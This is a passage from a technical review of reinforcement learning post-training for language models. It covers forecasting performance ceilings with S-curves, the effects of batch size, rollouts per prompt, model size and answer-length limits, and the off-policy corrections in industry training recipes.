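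### Forecasts that came true

The largest test was the run of 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and obtained a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run stayed close to the forecast. Fitting the curve to the whole run raised the ceiling only to 0.655. They had similar success with the mixture-of-experts model Llama-4 Scout, the leave-one-out runs, and the repeats of ScaleRL.

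The fitted parameters show how much of each run's gain was left to forecast.

| Run | Fitted up to | Share of total gain by then | Forecast up to | Share of total gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, larger batches | 50,000 GPU-hours | 93% | 100,000 GPU-hours | 98% |
| ScaleRL on Llama-4 Scout | 16,000 | 90% | 45,000 | 98% |
| ScaleRL, standard batches | 8,000 | 90% | 16,000 | 97% |

In the longest run, the second 50,000 GPU-hours brought less than 5% of the total gain. With a ceiling of 0.645, that is at most about three percentage points, whatever the starting pass rate was, so a prediction of no further progress would have been wrong by no more than that.

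The forecast is still useful to a developer deciding whether to pay for the second half of a run, and it shows that the recipe stayed stable. But it is little evidence of whether the ceiling could be predicted early in the run. A harder test would be to fit only the first 5,000 or 10,000 GPU-hours, but every S-curve fit that Khatri and colleagues report for this run uses data up to at least 50,000. They also forecast the rest of a run from its own first part, which is easier than predicting a large run from a separate small one.

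In *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) found independent support for the curve's shape. They fitted the curve to reinforcement learning runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. On average, they fitted the curve to the first 71% of a run's measurements, and it missed the rest by about 0.86 points.

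However, Ding and colleagues removed outliers before the final fit and fitted a longer or shorter part of each run depending on how quickly it converged. Some unstable runs did not follow the curve, so they used the best observed score as the ceiling for those. The result therefore supports the curve for stable runs, and a developer doesn't know in advance which runs will be stable.

### Why a rising curve hides its ceiling

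The ceiling is harder to predict from the forward ablations, because the basic runs stopped by 4,000 GPU-hours, while the pass rate was still climbing. Over a short stretch, a smooth curve plotted against the logarithm of compute looks almost straight. A straight line gives only a height and a slope, which are not enough to determine the S-curve's three unknowns. The missing information has to come from the bend that appears as progress slows.

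The table below compares two curves that start from an invented pass rate of 30%. The first uses ScaleRL's fitted values, including a ceiling of 0.61. The second uses a ceiling of 0.70, a B of 1.57 and a C_mid of 3,480 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.61 | Pass rate with a ceiling of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 38.3% | 38.4% |
| 2,500 | 45.3% | 44.9% |
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 52.2% |
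| 8,000 | 57.9% | 61.5% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 66.7% |

The curves differ by less than 0.4 points up to 4,000 GPU-hours, but by 6.5 points at 16,000. The smaller gap is about the size of the noise in a single measurement. A 4,000 GPU-hour run provides about 16 usable measurements, which averages out some of the noise, but a slow drift in the run could easily shift the fit from one curve to the other. Runs with nearly identical measured pass rates can therefore produce a nine-point difference between projected ceilings, like the one for the 32-bit output layer. The measured gap at the end of the shorter run is safer evidence than the gap between the ceilings.

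*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* reports this problem in small language models trained on chess. After reinforcement learning on 36 checkpoints, the ceiling was still "weakly identified" within the study's compute budget, so the main analysis uses a log-linear formula, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Only the 20-million-parameter models came close enough to levelling off for a ceiling to be fitted. The larger ones would have needed roughly ten times as much compute per run.

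For those smallest models, the fitted ceilings were plausible. They ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 across ten runs, and models that predicted chess moves better after pre-training tended to have higher ceilings. So the S-curve can give an informative ceiling when a run has gone far enough to show one.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the two formulas directly in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted an S-curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 steps, then continued both runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute.

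The log-linear curve and the S-curve were often almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast, while the mixed run levelled off on most of the benchmarks, as the S-curve predicted. How well each curve fit the early data gave little indication of which forecast would be more accurate.

Some of the fitted ceilings were clearly artefacts. For the mathematics run, the ceilings on MATH-500 and on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench were both 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. For the mixed run, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5% when compute was measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% when it was measured in steps. Steps took longer as the answers grew, so the curve has a different shape in each unit. A tweak that changes answer length could shift a fitted ceiling in the same way.

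Cheng and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the good early fits. In their simplified model, training makes the language model more likely to choose a valid reasoning strategy. Over a short part of that process, the S-curve and the log-linear curve both approximate the pass rate, with a maximum error that scales with the square of the range covered. Both should therefore fit a short stretch well, however the pass rate changes later. The proof assumes a single training prompt, so it is only a rough guide to real runs.

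### How large the error margins are

Khatri and colleagues based their 0.02 margin of error on three repeats of ScaleRL, in which the fitted ceilings varied by at most 0.015 in either direction. Few studies of this size include any repeats, but the margin is less strict than it looks.

A spread like that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.015. The gap between two single runs then has a standard error of about 0.02, so two equally good methods would differ by more than the margin about a third of the time. The gap would have to be around 0.04 to reach the usual 95% threshold. Three runs give only a rough idea of the standard deviation, with a 95% confidence interval from about half the estimate to six times the estimate.

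The margin also comes from runs of the finished recipe, with curves fitted to 8,000 GPU-hours. It is probably wider for the forward ablations, which had a less stable baseline, about half as much training and no reported repeats. The nine-point gain from 32-bit precision would exceed even a margin twice as wide, but smaller gains might not. The leave-one-out runs still support the finding that all the ceilings were similar, though they could have missed a real difference of two or three points.

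This uncertainty also affects the efficiency comparison, which used one shared ceiling for all the variants. Khatri and colleagues argue that if two methods have ceilings within 0.02 of each other, the one with the higher B after the refit is at least as efficient.

Suppose, however, that a variant follows ScaleRL's curve except that its true ceiling is 0.60, and the refit sets the ceiling to 0.61. If the variant starts from a pass rate of 30%, the best-fitting B over 16,000 GPU-hours falls from 1.92 to about 1.7. That one-point error changes B almost as much as switching from CISPO to DAPO's loss did in the study. The refit would still correctly rank the variant below ScaleRL, but its slightly lower ceiling would look like slower training.

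### Whether the ceiling applies to other problems

The forecasts in the Meta study are all for performance on held-out problems from the training collections, as is usual in pre-training research. Khatri and colleagues observed that runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-out problems kept rising. For such a run, even a perfect forecast of the held-out ceiling would be too optimistic a guide to performance on outside benchmarks.

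When Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on outside benchmarks, scores on mathematics, the main training subject, followed the fitted curves fairly well, but forecasts for programming and planning were less reliable. Scores on individual benchmarks were less predictable than their average.

A ranking of methods by ceiling may not carry over to another task either. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every proof. They included CISPO as a baseline because of its high ceiling in the Meta study, but it came last of three reinforcement learning methods when its output entropy collapsed. The best of the three trained the model on correct proofs of theorems it solved no more than half the time.

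This comparison may understate what CISPO could do. Bailey and colleagues chose each method's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates, by its results after 500,000 attempted proofs, but the comparison ran to millions. A rate that works well early could speed up a later collapse.

Their own method has the model write practice problems for itself. It overtook STP, an older method of the same kind, only after about a million attempts, so a comparison at 500,000 would have favoured STP.

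Bailey and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence outside the Meta study that fitted ceilings can be stable. They fitted an S-curve to the share of theorems that their method had proved at least once. Removing the last 30% of the data lowered the ceiling by 1.6%. Across 100 refits, each on a random half of the data, the ceiling had a standard deviation of 1.1%.

Part of this stability comes from the measure. A theorem still counts once the model has proved it, so the curve can never fall and neighbouring points are almost the same. All the refits also used a single training run, so they don't capture variation between seeds. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1% and treat fitted ceilings as a supplement to long runs rather than a substitute.

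One of their ablations shows why that caution is sensible. Their full method, which includes a model that grades the practice problems, had a fitted ceiling of 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without the grader. That 1.6-point gap is not much larger than the errors they found in the fit. The full method's lead at every point in the run is more convincing evidence that the grader helps.

### Which comparisons a short run can settle

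A short run can show which method reaches a given pass rate with less compute, as long as both methods reach it. If one gets to 50% after 2,000 GPU-hours and the other after 3,000, we can compare them without assuming anything about their ceilings. Repeating the runs with several seeds shows whether the difference is reliable.

A short run can also show that a method is unstable in a particular setup, but it can't show that a method will stay stable in a longer run. The S-curve fitted to early results always rises towards its ceiling, so it can't predict a breakdown like that of the GRPO recipe in the Meta study.

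Comparing ceilings takes longer. On the S-curve, a run makes 90% of its total gain after C_mid × 9^(1/B) GPU-hours, which is three to four times the midpoint for values of B near those in the Meta study. ScaleRL reaches that point after about 8,000 GPU-hours with standard batches and about 40,000 with larger batches, which raise its ceiling by 3.5 points. So the ceilings of slow-starting runs, which short comparisons undervalue, also take the longest to see.

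Once two stable runs have passed that point, a gap of more than four points between their ceilings is probably real, if other recipes vary as little as ScaleRL did. With three runs per method, the threshold falls to about 2.5 points. For shorter runs, a developer can refit the curve without the last third of the data and try a log-linear fit. If the estimated ceiling moves by more than the claimed gain, or the log-linear curve fits just as well, the data support a claim about speed but not about the ceiling.

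## Experiments that vary batch size, samples per prompt and model size

A fitted curve describes a run with one batch size, one limit on answer length and one model. Several teams have varied these settings and found that the choice that does better at a small budget often does worse at a large one. This matters because most published comparisons of tweaks use a single setting.

### Larger batches and longer answers in Meta's study

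Khatri and colleagues ran the ScaleRL recipe with three batch sizes, two limits on answer length and two models. The table gives the fitted values, with batch sizes counted in rollouts per update.

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | B | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: batch of 768, 14,000 tokens | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| Batch of 512 | 2,818 | 1.77 | 0.605 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
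| 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Batches of 512 and 768 gave nearly the same ceiling. The batch of 2,048 and the 32,000-token limit each took more than four times as much compute to reach the midpoint, but ended 3.5 points higher.

If every run starts from a pass rate of 30%, the standard run reaches 57.9% after 8,000 GPU-hours and the large-batch run reaches 42.8%. On the fitted curves, the large-batch run overtakes the standard one at about 38,000 GPU-hours, and the run with longer answers does so at about 34,500. A different starting pass rate would shift these crossing points by several thousand GPU-hours. A developer with 16,000 GPU-hours, the length of Meta's leave-one-out runs, should therefore choose the smaller batch, while one with 100,000 should choose the larger.

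With only one run at each batch size, the 3.5-point difference is slightly too small to be confident that the ceilings differ. But the large-batch run also did much better on outside benchmarks, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Entropy fell along nearly the same path per step in both runs, so the large-batch run's advantage didn't come from keeping its answers more varied.

The slow start may be partly due to the compute used per step. The largest run took 7,400 steps in 100,000 GPU-hours, or about 13.5 GPU-hours per step, compared with roughly 1.5 early in a standard run. Each step used nine times the compute for 2.7 times as many rollouts, perhaps because the large-batch run generated longer answers. The two midpoints would be much closer together if measured in rollouts instead of GPU-hours.

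The learning rate may also have contributed. Khatri and colleagues report one learning rate for their reinforcement learning runs and do not mention adjusting it for batch size.

### When a larger batch saves time

A larger batch averages the gradient over more rollouts, so each update is less noisy and can safely be larger. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested raising the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so that a batch four times as large gets twice the learning rate.

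A team at Tencent trained a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with GRPO on 4,853 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per prompt and the same hardware throughout. They measured how long each version took to reach about 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025.

| Prompts per update | Rollouts needed | Rollouts per hour, relative to 128 prompts | Hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 102,000 | 0.73 | 13.6 |
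| 128 | 123,000 | 1.00 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 123,000 | 1.25 | 9.5 |
| 1,024 | 123,000 | 1.41 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 197,000 | 1.30 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 197,000 | 1.36 | 14.0 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 205,000 | 1.17 | 16.9 |

The model learned about the same amount from each rollout at all batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 prompts. Larger batches saved time because a chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce the next token, whether it is writing one answer or many, so writing more answers at once adds relatively little time. Above 1,024 prompts, the model needed 60% more rollouts, which outweighed the extra speed.

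In the last row, doubling the batch from 128 to 256 prompts cut the time by 20% with the higher learning rate but increased it by 42% with the old one. A researcher who changed only the batch size would wrongly conclude that larger batches are harmful.

The rollout counts are approximate because Li and colleagues tested the model only at widely spaced checkpoints. Their runs were also short. The 1,024-prompt version reached the target after 15 updates and 123,000 rollouts, less than 1% of the roughly 15 million in Meta's longest run. The experiment therefore shows that a larger batch doesn't have to start slowly, but not how batch size affects the performance ceiling. The higher learning rate might also make a run of several thousand steps unstable.

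### Does the best number of rollouts grow with the budget?

The number of rollouts per prompt affects both the quality of GRPO's learning signal and how much compute training takes. Three studies reached apparently different conclusions about how many to use.

In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They varied the number of rollouts per prompt only on the 7-billion-parameter models, trying 4, 8, 16 and 32. The model learned the most from a given number of problems with 32 rollouts. For a given amount of compute, fewer rollouts per prompt worked better at low budgets and more worked better at high ones.

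Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found the same pattern over a much wider range. They used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how to divide a budget of

C = problems per update × rollouts per problem × number of updates

Their main model was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. They trained it separately on easy problems, which it initially solved in 30–60% of attempts, and hard ones, which it solved in at most about 6%. With 32 problems per update, the best number of rollouts per problem rose with the budget before levelling off. It levelled off at 512 on easy problems, where 2,048 rollouts brought no further improvement, and at a lower number on hard problems.

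On easy problems, the extra rollouts mainly increased the share that the model solved in all four attempts, while on hard problems they increased the share it solved at least once. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight rollouts have an 8% chance of including a correct answer, and 128 have a 72% chance. But many of the hard problems remained unsolved even with large groups, so a very large group wasted compute that could have gone to more updates.

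The best number of samples per prompt also depended on the size of the problem set. With 500 easy problems instead of 6,000, it levelled off at 256, and training with 512 led to overfitting. The benefit of more samples per prompt can therefore depend on having enough different problems.

Theory predicts the opposite for a model training on one problem, where more updates should be a better use of compute than more rollouts. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to interference, in which an update that helps with one problem undoes progress on another. At equal compute, training with eight rollouts per easy problem left some problems almost unsolved and others nearly mastered, while training with 128 spread the progress more evenly.

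### Testing whether a less noisy baseline explains the benefit

Larger groups might also help because they give a more precise estimate of the average reward, which GRPO uses as the baseline for its advantages. Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation with three versions of GRPO, each with 128 problems per update.

| Rollouts used for the baseline | Rollouts used for the update | Result |
|---|---|---|
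| 256 | 256 | Best |
| 256 | 64, chosen at random | About the same as the version below |
| 64 | 64 | About the same as the version above |

A more precise baseline brought almost no benefit on its own. But with 64 rollouts, the average already has a standard error of at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, so there was little left to improve. With eight rollouts, the error can reach 0.18, so a better baseline might still help.

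Cheng and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from broader exploration. Their experiment supports this less clearly, because the best version also trained on four times as many rollouts per update, which makes the gradient less noisy. A version with 512 problems and 64 rollouts each would have had the same total batch size and could have separated the effect of exploration from that of batch size.

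### What each experiment held fixed

Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch at 768 rollouts and varied how many rollouts each prompt received. The fitted ceilings were 0.585 with 8 rollouts per prompt (96 prompts), 0.610 with 16 (48 prompts), 0.590 with 24 (32 prompts) and 0.595 with 32 (24 prompts). These show no consistent trend, and the researchers describe the choice as second-order for both ceiling and efficiency.

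The table shows why these results conflict less than they seem to.

| Experiment | Rollouts per prompt | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 4 to 32 | Prompts per update | Best number rises with compute |
| Cheng and colleagues, main experiment | 8 to 2,048 | 32 problems per update | Best number rises, then levels off |
| Cheng and colleagues, fixed batch | Wide range | Total of 8,192 rollouts | Best number rises on easy problems, erratic on hard ones |
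| Li and colleagues | 8 and 16 | Total of 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts | Similar learning |
| Khatri and colleagues | 8 to 32 | Total of 768 rollouts | Little difference |

In the first two experiments, more rollouts per prompt also meant a larger total batch. Tan and colleagues list a batch size of 512 and explain that the group size changes the compute per update, which implies that the number of prompts stayed the same. The total batch would then have grown eightfold between groups of 4 and 32. Much of the benefit of more rollouts may have come from this larger batch, since training with larger batches in Meta's study also improved more slowly at first but reached a higher final performance.

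The real disagreement is with the fixed-batch experiment by Cheng and colleagues, in which the total number of rollouts never changed. On easy problems, using more rollouts per prompt and fewer prompts worked better as training went on. Changing the number of rollouts per prompt moved the score by up to 9.2%, while changing the number of prompts moved it by only 1.9%. On hard problems the figures were 3.1% and 2.2%, so neither choice clearly mattered more.

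That experiment used a total batch more than ten times as large as Meta's and covered a wider range of group sizes. Khatri and colleagues suggest that clearer differences might emerge with batches above 2,000, so both results could be right. For a batch of around a thousand rollouts, the total seems to matter more than how a developer divides it between prompts and samples per prompt.

These results make it harder to compare tweaks that depend on the group of rollouts for each prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation relies on an estimate that improves with group size, and filtering out prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward removes fewer prompts when groups are large. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, all eight rollouts fail in 43% of groups, but all 64 fail in only 0.1%. A tweak that lets the model learn from prompts where every rollout fails could therefore look valuable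 with eight rollouts and nearly useless with 64.

Cheng and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied outputs, gave the best results on their easy problem set but made training unstable on their hard one. A recommendation based on only one set would have been wrong for the other.

### Model size

Tan and colleagues compared model sizes at equal compute and repeated each setup three times. Larger models usually did better, but the 32-billion-parameter model initially outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one. Each update takes less compute on the smaller model, so it received more updates for the same total compute.

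They describe the results with a power law in which the error rate, 1 minus the pass rate, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −k. The exponent depends on the number of parameters, N:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

K_max is the highest value the efficiency k could reach, and N₀ is the model size at which k is half of K_max. For the base models, one fit gives a K_max of 0.152 and an N₀ of 17.4 billion parameters. On that fit, doubling the compute removes about 3% of the remaining error at 7 billion, 6.6% at 32 billion and 8.1% at 72 billion. Efficiency keeps rising with model size, but more and more slowly. Unlike Meta's curve, this formula has no separate ceiling, so it is unsuitable for predicting where a long run will level off.

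In Meta's study, Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Some GSPO runs broke down on both models. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the runs on the smaller model, but repeated restarts failed on Scout. Khatri and colleagues looked for a bug in their implementation and found none. Zheng and colleagues had reported that GSPO made training more stable on a different mixture-of-experts model, so a benefit on one model of this type may not carry over to another.

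The problem a tweak addresses can also be rarer in a larger model. Throughout training, fewer than 2% of Scout's answers ran past the length limit, while the smaller model's share stayed below 5% for most of the run. A better way of handling cut-off answers would therefore affect fewer rollouts on Scout. Raising the limit to about 32,000 tokens had a similar effect on the dense model, where truncation briefly reached 4% before falling below 2%.

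The Scout experiments changed model size and architecture together, so they can't show which one caused the difference in results. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* also found that rankings reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Even so, the two findings together give developers good reason to repeat a small-model comparison at larger scale before relying on it.

### Gains at short answer limits that become losses at long ones

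Training usually cuts off answers at a fixed length to save compute. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the finished model is allowed to write much longer answers. They trained three small models with GRPO for 300 steps, using two answer limits per model and three seeds per limit, for a total of 18 runs.

The table shows the average change in accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025, compared with the untrained model at the same token limit. The longest test limit was 64,000 tokens for Qwen and 16,000 for the others.

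| Model | Limit in training (tokens) | Change at that limit (points) | Change at longest limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4,000 | +34.8 | −30.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8,000 | +42.4 | −24.6 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 1,000 | +10.9 | −24.8 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 2,000 | +14.8 | −20.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 1,000 | +23.3 | −25.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 2,000 | +12.6 | −13.1 |

All 18 runs showed this reversal. An answer that hit the limit without a solution earned no reward, so training favoured shorter reasoning. When allowed 64,000 tokens, the untrained Qwen model used about 27,000 on average, while the version trained with a limit of 4,000 used about 5,000.

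The large gains at short limits partly reflect a low starting point, since the untrained Qwen model never finished an AIME answer within 4,000 tokens. Making it answer at the limit raised its score by 8.9 points, about a quarter of the gain from training, so finishing on time doesn't explain most of the gain. At the longest limit, making the trained model continue its reasoning did not improve its AIME score, so stopping early doesn't fully explain the loss.

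The effect was weaker on other tasks. When Qwen was trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens and tested with 64,000, it lost only 2.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench. Its answers were 59% shorter on GPQA-Diamond and 78% shorter on LiveCodeBench, which could make the small loss worthwhile for a developer who pays per token.

Zavidnyi and colleagues then changed parts of the training method while keeping the 8,000-token limit. The table gives Qwen's AIME accuracy in percent at four test limits.

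| Training method | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.3 | 9.2 | 34.2 | 78.8 |
| GRPO | 22.7 | 50.4 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Dr. GRPO's length normalization | 21.9 | 48.4 | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| DAPO's length penalty | 27.2 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 50.0 |
| Overlong filtering | 16.1 | 38.3 | 56.8 | 59.7 |
| Stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01) | 8.9 | 32.4 | 57.5 | 70.1 |
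| Forced answer after a cut-off | 0.1 | 7.0 | 31.6 | 77.2 |

A different trained version scores highest at each token limit: DAPO's length penalty at 4,000, plain GRPO at 8,000, the KL penalty at 16,000 and forced answers at 64,000. The KL penalty lowers the score by 18 points at the training limit but raises it by nearly 14 at the longest limit. Overlong filtering goes from 12 points behind GRPO to 3 points ahead.

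Each version was run only once and the test has 60 problems, so the one-point differences at 16,000 tokens are not informative. The reversal in the KL penalty's effect is much larger and is consistent with the penalty's purpose of keeping the model close to the original, which was good at long reasoning.

The final column alone is not enough to compare the versions. Forced answers preserved nearly all of the model's ability to use long answers, but mainly because training had changed the model so little. No version kept both GRPO's full gain at 8,000 tokens and the untrained model's score at 64,000.

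The accuracy loss depended on the training problems. About 79% of the untrained model's answers to the main training problems ran past 8,000 tokens, and GRPO on those problems lowered its accuracy by 22.3 points at the longest limit. Training on easier problems from GSM8K, where 24% of answers ran past 8,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by 6.8 points. Meta's 8-billion-parameter model had already trained on reasoning shorter than 12,000 tokens, so it was probably less vulnerable. It is still unknown whether much larger models lose as much accuracy.

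### Comparing tweaks when the best setting moves

A method can look better in a comparison at one setting because it happens to suit that setting. The result can also depend on whether runs are compared by training steps or by GPU-hours. If two runs differ in batch size, comparing them after the same number of steps favours the larger batch, because it has trained on more rollouts. Comparing them after the same few thousand GPU-hours may favour the smaller one. Each method also needs a learning rate that suits its batch size, or the comparison may mostly measure which method works better with the wrong rate.

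Measuring whether a tweak's gain changes with scale takes more runs than measuring the gain itself. A developer has to run both the baseline and the tweaked version at the smaller and larger settings, and the noise from all four runs adds up. If runs vary as little as ScaleRL's did, one pair measures a gain with a standard error of about 2 points, and the difference between two gains has a standard error of about 3. Even if a five-point gain disappeared at the larger setting, four runs couldn't reliably distinguish that from chance. Running each version three times at each setting, for a total of 12 runs, would reduce the error to about 1.7 points.

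Checking the effect of answer length takes much less compute because it requires no further training, only a longer test. A developer can generate answers once at the longest limit, then calculate the score at every shorter limit by marking unfinished answers wrong. This would reveal a reversal like those in the last table.

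## What developers report from large training runs

Developers of very large models must choose their tweaks before they know how the run will go. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash version, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). MiniMax estimated the rental cost of its M1 run at about $0.53 million, or roughly $2 per GPU-hour. At that price, Xiaomi's larger budget would buy about 1.3 million GPU-hours, three times the compute of Meta's whole ablation study. Developers are unlikely to repeat such a run just to learn what one clipping rule contributed, so technical reports show which tweaks they chose but seldom how the same run would have gone without them.

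### The recipes

MiniMax trained M1 with CISPO and DAPO's dynamic sampling and length penalty, without a KL penalty. Its published comparison for CISPO used a dense Qwen model, not M1.

Some of the lesser-known fixes in *MiniMax-M1* may have mattered as much as the loss. The optimizer, AdamW, divides the running average of each gradient by a measure of its usual size plus a small constant. Most of M1's gradients were below 10⁻¹⁴, while the default constant in VeRL, a popular training library, is 10⁻⁸. With that default, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ produces an update about a million times too small. MiniMax lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵. A comparison of losses on M1 with the default optimizer settings might have shown that none of them worked. MiniMax also cut off any answer after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

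Mistral and DeepSeek both kept GRPO but treated the KL penalty differently. Mistral's engineers dropped it because the model drifts far from the reference copy anyway, and they could not justify the compute for running that copy (*Magistral*, 2025). They also raised the upper clipping limit and, according to Khatri and colleagues, used batch-level normalization. DeepSeek's engineers kept a KL term and corrected a bias in how GRPO estimates it from stale rollouts (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025). Both companies completed their runs, so neither keeping nor dropping the penalty can be essential.

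DeepSeek also leaves a wrong answer out of the update if the current model's probabilities have moved too far from those the generation software recorded. It reports that this stabilized some otherwise unstable training setups.

In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team said GSPO had contributed to its latest Qwen3 models. In December, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a token-level loss instead in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, whose experiments took hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours.

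Xiaomi's Pro model has 1.02 trillion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for each token. About two-thirds of its training tasks involved programming. Each update used 16 rollouts for each of 1,568 prompts, or about 3 billion tokens. During reinforcement learning, the model's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

Xiaomi calls its algorithm GRPO, but the loss is closer to CISPO's. It weights each token by its importance ratio and drops tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, initially 0.2 to 5. In a correct rollout, a token with a ratio of 3 has no effect under DAPO's limit of 1.28, but gets a weight of 3 under both Xiaomi's loss and CISPO with a cap of 5. At a ratio of 7, CISPO gives the token a weight of 5, while Xiaomi's loss drops it. Counting algorithm names across reports would miss this similarity. Xiaomi also adjusted the limits during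 the run to keep entropy in a normal range, so the result can't be credited to a single clipping rule.

| Model or experiment | Loss | Advantage | Handling of off-policy data | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | CISPO, no KL penalty | Prompt mean and standard deviation | Capped importance weights, 32-bit output layer | 16 updates per batch |
| Magistral (June 2025) | GRPO with a higher upper limit, no KL penalty | Prompt mean, batch standard deviation | Clipping, PipelineRL | – |
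| Qwen's GSPO test (July 2025) | GSPO | Prompt mean and standard deviation | Clipping of whole answers | 4 updates per batch |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | GRPO with a corrected KL estimate | – | Removal of wrong answers that have drifted too far | – |
| Qwen's stability tests (December 2025) | Token-level policy gradient with clipping | Prompt mean | Truncated importance sampling, replayed routing | 1,024 rollouts per update |
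| MiMo-V2.6 (October 2026) | GRPO with wide limits | Prompt mean | Token removal, replayed routing, frozen router | 25,088 rollouts per update |

A run can use a huge number of tokens and cost a lot of money but include few updates. Xiaomi's timeline of interruptions covers 30 updates, while Meta's longest run had 7,400. The success of Xiaomi's run is therefore weak evidence about tweaks that guard against faults that build up over thousands of updates.

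### One token, two probabilities

Every recipe in the table includes some defence against off-policy data. The data is off-policy partly because one program generates the rollouts and another trains the model. Engineers optimize each program for its own job, so the two do the same calculation in different ways and make different rounding errors. In *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens to which the generator gave a probability of 1 and the trainer gave a probability of 0.

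The full importance ratio has two factors:

(new trainer probability / generator probability) = (old trainer probability / generator probability) × (new trainer probability / old trainer probability)

The first factor is the mismatch between the programs, and the second is staleness. Suppose the generator gives a token a probability of 0.40, the trainer gives it 0.50 with the same parameters, and an update raises the trainer's probability to 0.55. The mismatch is 0.50/0.40 = 1.25, the staleness is 0.55/0.50 = 1.1, and the full ratio is 0.55/0.40 = 1.375.

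Standard GRPO implementations take both probabilities from the trainer, so they calculate only the second factor. Before the first update, that factor is exactly 1, which makes the data look fresh even though the rollouts came from a slightly different model. This mismatch biases the gradient.

Small errors in token probabilities add up over long answers. If the logarithm of each token's probability is off by a random amount of about 0.01, the total error over 10,000 tokens is about 1, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number. The probability of the whole answer is then typically off by a factor of about 2.7. In a mixture-of-experts model, a tiny rounding difference can also send a token to different experts, which makes these errors larger.

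Yao and colleagues correct for the mismatch with truncated importance sampling, which applies the first factor up to a cap. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, generating rollouts in 8-bit precision and training in 16-bit to make the mismatch large. With one update per batch, a basic policy gradient with the correction was the most stable method, and removing the correction made training collapse quickly.

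They also explain when a token-level correction is good enough. The reward is given for the whole answer, so the exact correction is the product of all its token ratios, which varies too much to use. If each ratio is 1 + δ and the δs are small, the product is close to 1 plus their sum, and a token-level loss has nearly the right gradient. For 1,000 tokens with a δ of 0.0001 each, the product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.100. With a δ of 0.001, they are 2.72 and 2.00. The approximation therefore fails when either mismatch or staleness is large.

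When Zheng and colleagues made several updates per batch, they needed both clipping and Routing Replay, which makes the trainer reuse recorded choices of which experts to use. One version replays the choices the trainer made with the old parameters, and the other replays the generator's choices. Replaying the trainer's choices worked better with two updates per batch, but with four or eight it did worse than replaying the generator's choices and training eventually collapsed. With a single update, replaying the generator's choices reduced the mismatch but did not improve scores. The paper that introduced this version had reported a benefit with a single update, but its experiments ran for at most 180 steps and generated rollouts in higher precision.

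Replay's recorded choices go out of date as the router learns. *PR2* (2026) proposes predicting how the router will change, so that the generator can use the experts the router is likely to select later. Xiaomi took a simpler approach and froze the router, but it still replays the generator's choices of experts. It also replays the short list of candidate tokens from which the generator drew each token, so that the trainer calculates probabilities over the same list.

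### Can better precision replace the corrections?

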